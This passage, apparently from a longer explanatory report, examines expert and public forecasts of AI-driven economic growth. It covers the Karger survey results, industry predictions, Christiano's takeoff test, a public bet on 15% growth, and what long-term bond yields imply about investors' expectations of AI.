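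- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days and outperform any freelance software engineer or paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents then forecast average annual GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049, overall and within each scenario. The table shows the average probability respondents gave the rapid scenario and their median growth forecasts, with the two AI groups combined.

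| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts already include some gain from AI. The economists' forecast of 2.5% for this decade is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%.

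No group's median forecast is close to 30% growth, even in the scenario where AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, about a quarter of the AI specialists expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, much higher than the median.

### Why rapid AI progress adds so little

The economists think there is a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, so they don't expect low growth because they expect weak AI. Their median forecasts for this decade are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

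0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

which matches their overall forecast. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

The timing of the questions explains part of that for this decade. The growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, but AI in the scenario may not reach the specified abilities until the end of 2030, so most of the effect would come later. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is more surprising, because the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%, even though firms would by then have had about fifteen years to use AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

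In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow adoption, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce growth, through social unrest, people leaving the workforce, or a catastrophe caused by AI.

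A shrinking workforce would make GDP grow more slowly than labour productivity. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Labour productivity would grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, about twice its average since 1947, while GDP would grow by 3.5%.

The survey could also have missed a boom between its two periods, because it didn't ask about growth from 2030 to 2044. Someone who expected AI to raise output by half during the 2030s, and growth then to return to 3%, could still have given ordinary forecasts for both periods. Karger and colleagues filled the gap with a straight line between the two forecasts. On that assumption, GDP in 2050 is $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% higher than in the overall forecast.

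The survey's design may also have held the forecasts down. The survey page prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Anthropic surveyed Americans about AI's abilities instead of growth, and their answers implied growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. The public's direct forecast for the five years before that was 2.4%.

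Karger and colleagues also measured what the economists disagree about. About 84% of the variance in their growth forecasts for this decade comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% comes from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen. This contradicts Cunningham's view that economists and AI researchers mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. But each scenario combines software with robots, so two people who chose the same one may have imagined quite different technology. The survey may also have included few people with the most extreme expectations about AI.

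### A second panel in early 2026

Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts a shorter version of the questions. Karger and colleagues compare the results with those of the main survey. The table gives medians, and those in the first column are lower than the averages above.

| Group and survey | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid |
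|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, main survey | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Economists, panel | 20% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI specialists, main survey | 15% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| AI specialists, panel | 23% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters, main survey | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters, panel | 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

Compared with the main survey, the panel's economists considered rapid AI progress twice as likely but forecast the same growth for this decade. The panel had different members and answered later than most people in the main survey, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind. But they suggest that few economists will expect fast growth just because new AI models are impressive.

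### Predictions from people in AI

Moll and Imas collect several predictions of far higher growth from people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

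| Prediction | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median economist, overall | 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 |
| Median AI specialist, late 2040s if rapid | 5.3% | 13 | 1.7 |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | 7.3 to 5 | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year, but Douglas's phrase doesn't include a time period for each doubling. Two doublings in a decade require growth of only 15% a year, and three require 23%.

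Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe what could happen, whereas the survey asked for a median. Someone could agree with Amodei that growth might reach 15% and still give 3% as the most likely figure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner also thought several doublings of the economy a year were quite possible. Two doublings a year for ten years would make the economy about a million times as large, so such growth could only be brief.

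On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk wrote that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, ForkLog reported. He was talking about the United States, where growth would have to reach 10% by June 2027 for his first prediction to hold. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3% for 2026.

Amodei, Douglas and Musk all work for or own AI companies, which gain if investors expect fast growth. They may also know more than economists about unreleased AI systems. But knowing about AI systems doesn't help much in predicting how long a hospital or a building firm will take to use them, and the survey suggests that most of the disagreement is about questions like this.

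### Christiano's test for gradual progress

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test of whether powerful AI had arrived gradually or suddenly. The arrival counts as gradual if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins.

Doubling in four years requires average growth of

2^(1/4) − 1 = 18.9% a year

about six times the current rate. Growth doesn't have to be steady. If it were 12%, 17%, 22% and 27% in successive years, output would double over the four years, and a later year of 100% growth would count as gradual. If growth instead went 3%, 5%, 8%, 20% and then 100%, output would have risen by only 40% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so progress would count as sudden.

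The order matters because any four-year period that includes a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. Without the requirement on order, a jump straight from 3% annual growth to 100% would pass the test.

Self-reinforcing growth can be gradual by this definition. On the smooth hyperbolic path described earlier, where *e* is the strength of the feedback, output in the four years before the first one-year doubling multiplies by

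(1 + 4 × (1 − 2^(−*e*)))^(1/*e*)

Output grows more than fourfold in those years with Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for *e*, and triples with Kremer's value of 1. The path fails the test only if *e* is above 2, so a sudden takeoff would require either much stronger feedback than economic history suggests or a break in the trend.

If AI progress is gradual in this sense, growth near 19% would be obvious in the official figures, and governments would have time to react before output began to double every year. If progress is sudden, they might see only a few years of somewhat high growth before the doubling began.

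However, Christiano's test measures the economy rather than AI, and AI could become very capable while firms were still slow to use it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks growth will probably stay at around 5% a year until that happens. In that case the economy would never double in a single year, and nobody could see the danger coming from growth figures.

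Others doubt that output could double in a year. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this can't happen in a world where building permits take a decade. He doesn't think AI could talk regulators into approving everything, because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be. His argument is strong for countries with slow permits, but matters less if some large economies decide to build quickly.

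### Moll's bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who think explosive growth could come soon. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033.

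| Fast-growth side | Stake | Opponent | Opponent's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The stakes rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, the money goes to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%:

0.2 × $40,000 = 0.8 × $10,000

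MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think the chance is higher than 20%, and Moll and Ho think it is lower. The odds don't show how far apart the two sides are, because someone who thought the chance was 25% and someone who thought it was 15% could both expect to make money.

The bet compares output with its earlier peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 88 in a deep recession and climbs to 102 a year later. That is 16% above the bottom but only 2% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side doesn't win. The peak has to come from a quarter at least a year earlier, so several years of moderate growth can't add up to a win either.

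This rule can also exclude some real AI booms. If output fell by 10% in a recession and AI then raised it by 25% in one year, it would be only 12.5% above the old peak. Another clause limits the population to humans. Without it, output per "person" could fall during a boom if statisticians ever counted AI systems as people.

If the fast-growth side won the bet and AI was the cause, which the terms don't require, the result would show that AI can raise output in a large, rich economy faster than many economists thought possible. It would not show that growth would stay high. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 16.6% higher at the start of 2030 than a year before. If the population grew by 0.5%, GDP per person would rise by about 16%, enough to win the bet. But the gain in that scenario is a level effect, which raises output without permanently raising its growth rate.

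A win for Moll and Ho would rule out only the fastest growth before 2034. They would still win if GDP per person grew by 10% every year from 2028 to 2033, which would make Americans 77% richer in six years, or if explosive growth began in 2035. A win would be consistent with both Moll and Imas's forecast of 4% to 5% growth and no noticeable effect from AI.

### Why expected AI growth should raise interest rates

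Far more money depends on the bond market than on any such bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected advanced AI soon.

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Many would borrow to spend more now. With more borrowers and fewer lenders, interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that an expected catastrophe should have the same effect, since people who think they may die soon also have little reason to save.

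Interest rates are a clearer signal than share prices of whether investors expect AI to bring either fast growth or a catastrophe. Fast growth would raise company profits and a catastrophe would destroy them, so share prices might not change if investors thought both were possible. Either expectation should push interest rates up.

The standard formula is

*r* = ρ + θ × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much. A yearly chance of human extinction adds directly to ρ, so a 1% annual risk raises the interest rate by about one percentage point.

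With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, consumption growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If θ is 2, the rates are 5% and 21%.

A long-term bond reflects the average over its whole life. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then rises to 10% for twenty. With θ at 1, the yield on a 30-year bond would be

(10 × 3% + 20 × 11%) / 30 = 8.3%

Investors who were sure of this would therefore demand more than 8% a year after inflation.

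Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 1.5% in early 2023 and around 2.5% in 2025. With the same values of ρ and θ, a yield of 2.5% corresponds to expected growth of 1.5% a year. Chow and colleagues see two possible explanations for low long-term rates. Either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they are badly underestimating it. Anyone who believes the second explanation could bet on it by selling long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise.

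### What bond yields can and can't rule out

Low yields are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence of whether they think it has a modest chance. The next table applies the same model to investors who are unsure whether growth will stay at 2% or jump to 10% after ten years. The last column gives the yield if they instead expect 2% growth but fear that everyone will die before the bond matures.

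| Chance of the unusual outcome | 30-year yield, fast growth | 30-year yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

A 10% chance of fast growth adds only 0.3 percentage points to the annual yield on a thirty-year bond. Investors who become very rich will have little need for the bond's payment, so a 10% chance of that lowers its price by at most 10%. Over thirty years, this raises the annual yield by at most about 0.35 points, however fast growth becomes.

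In this model, a 26% chance of extinction within thirty years would raise yields by one percentage point, as much as they rose between 2023 and 2025. Heavier government borrowing or changes in how investors expect central banks to act could equally have caused that rise. AI companies also borrow to build data centres, which can raise interest rates even if the data centres never raise productivity.

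Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The formula treats economic growth as having more of the same goods, so that each extra dollar matters less, but growth can also bring new goods. If people expected AI to develop a treatment that added twenty healthy years to their lives, they might save *more* now to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

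Interest rates also depend on who gets the extra income. If AI makes shareholders rich but leaves many workers without jobs, workers who fear this will save more in advance, which pushes rates down. The *g* in the formula is the growth that savers expect in their own consumption, which could be quite different from GDP growth.

Even investors who are sure the market is wrong may not correct it. Someone who bets on AI by shorting long-term bonds may have to wait years for other investors to agree, and can lose money in the meantime. If they expect a catastrophe, they also need prices to move early enough for them to spend the profit.

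The bond market and Moll's bet can therefore both be right. In the same model, a 20% chance of a single year of 15% growth within the next ten years would raise the ten-year yield by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary market movements.
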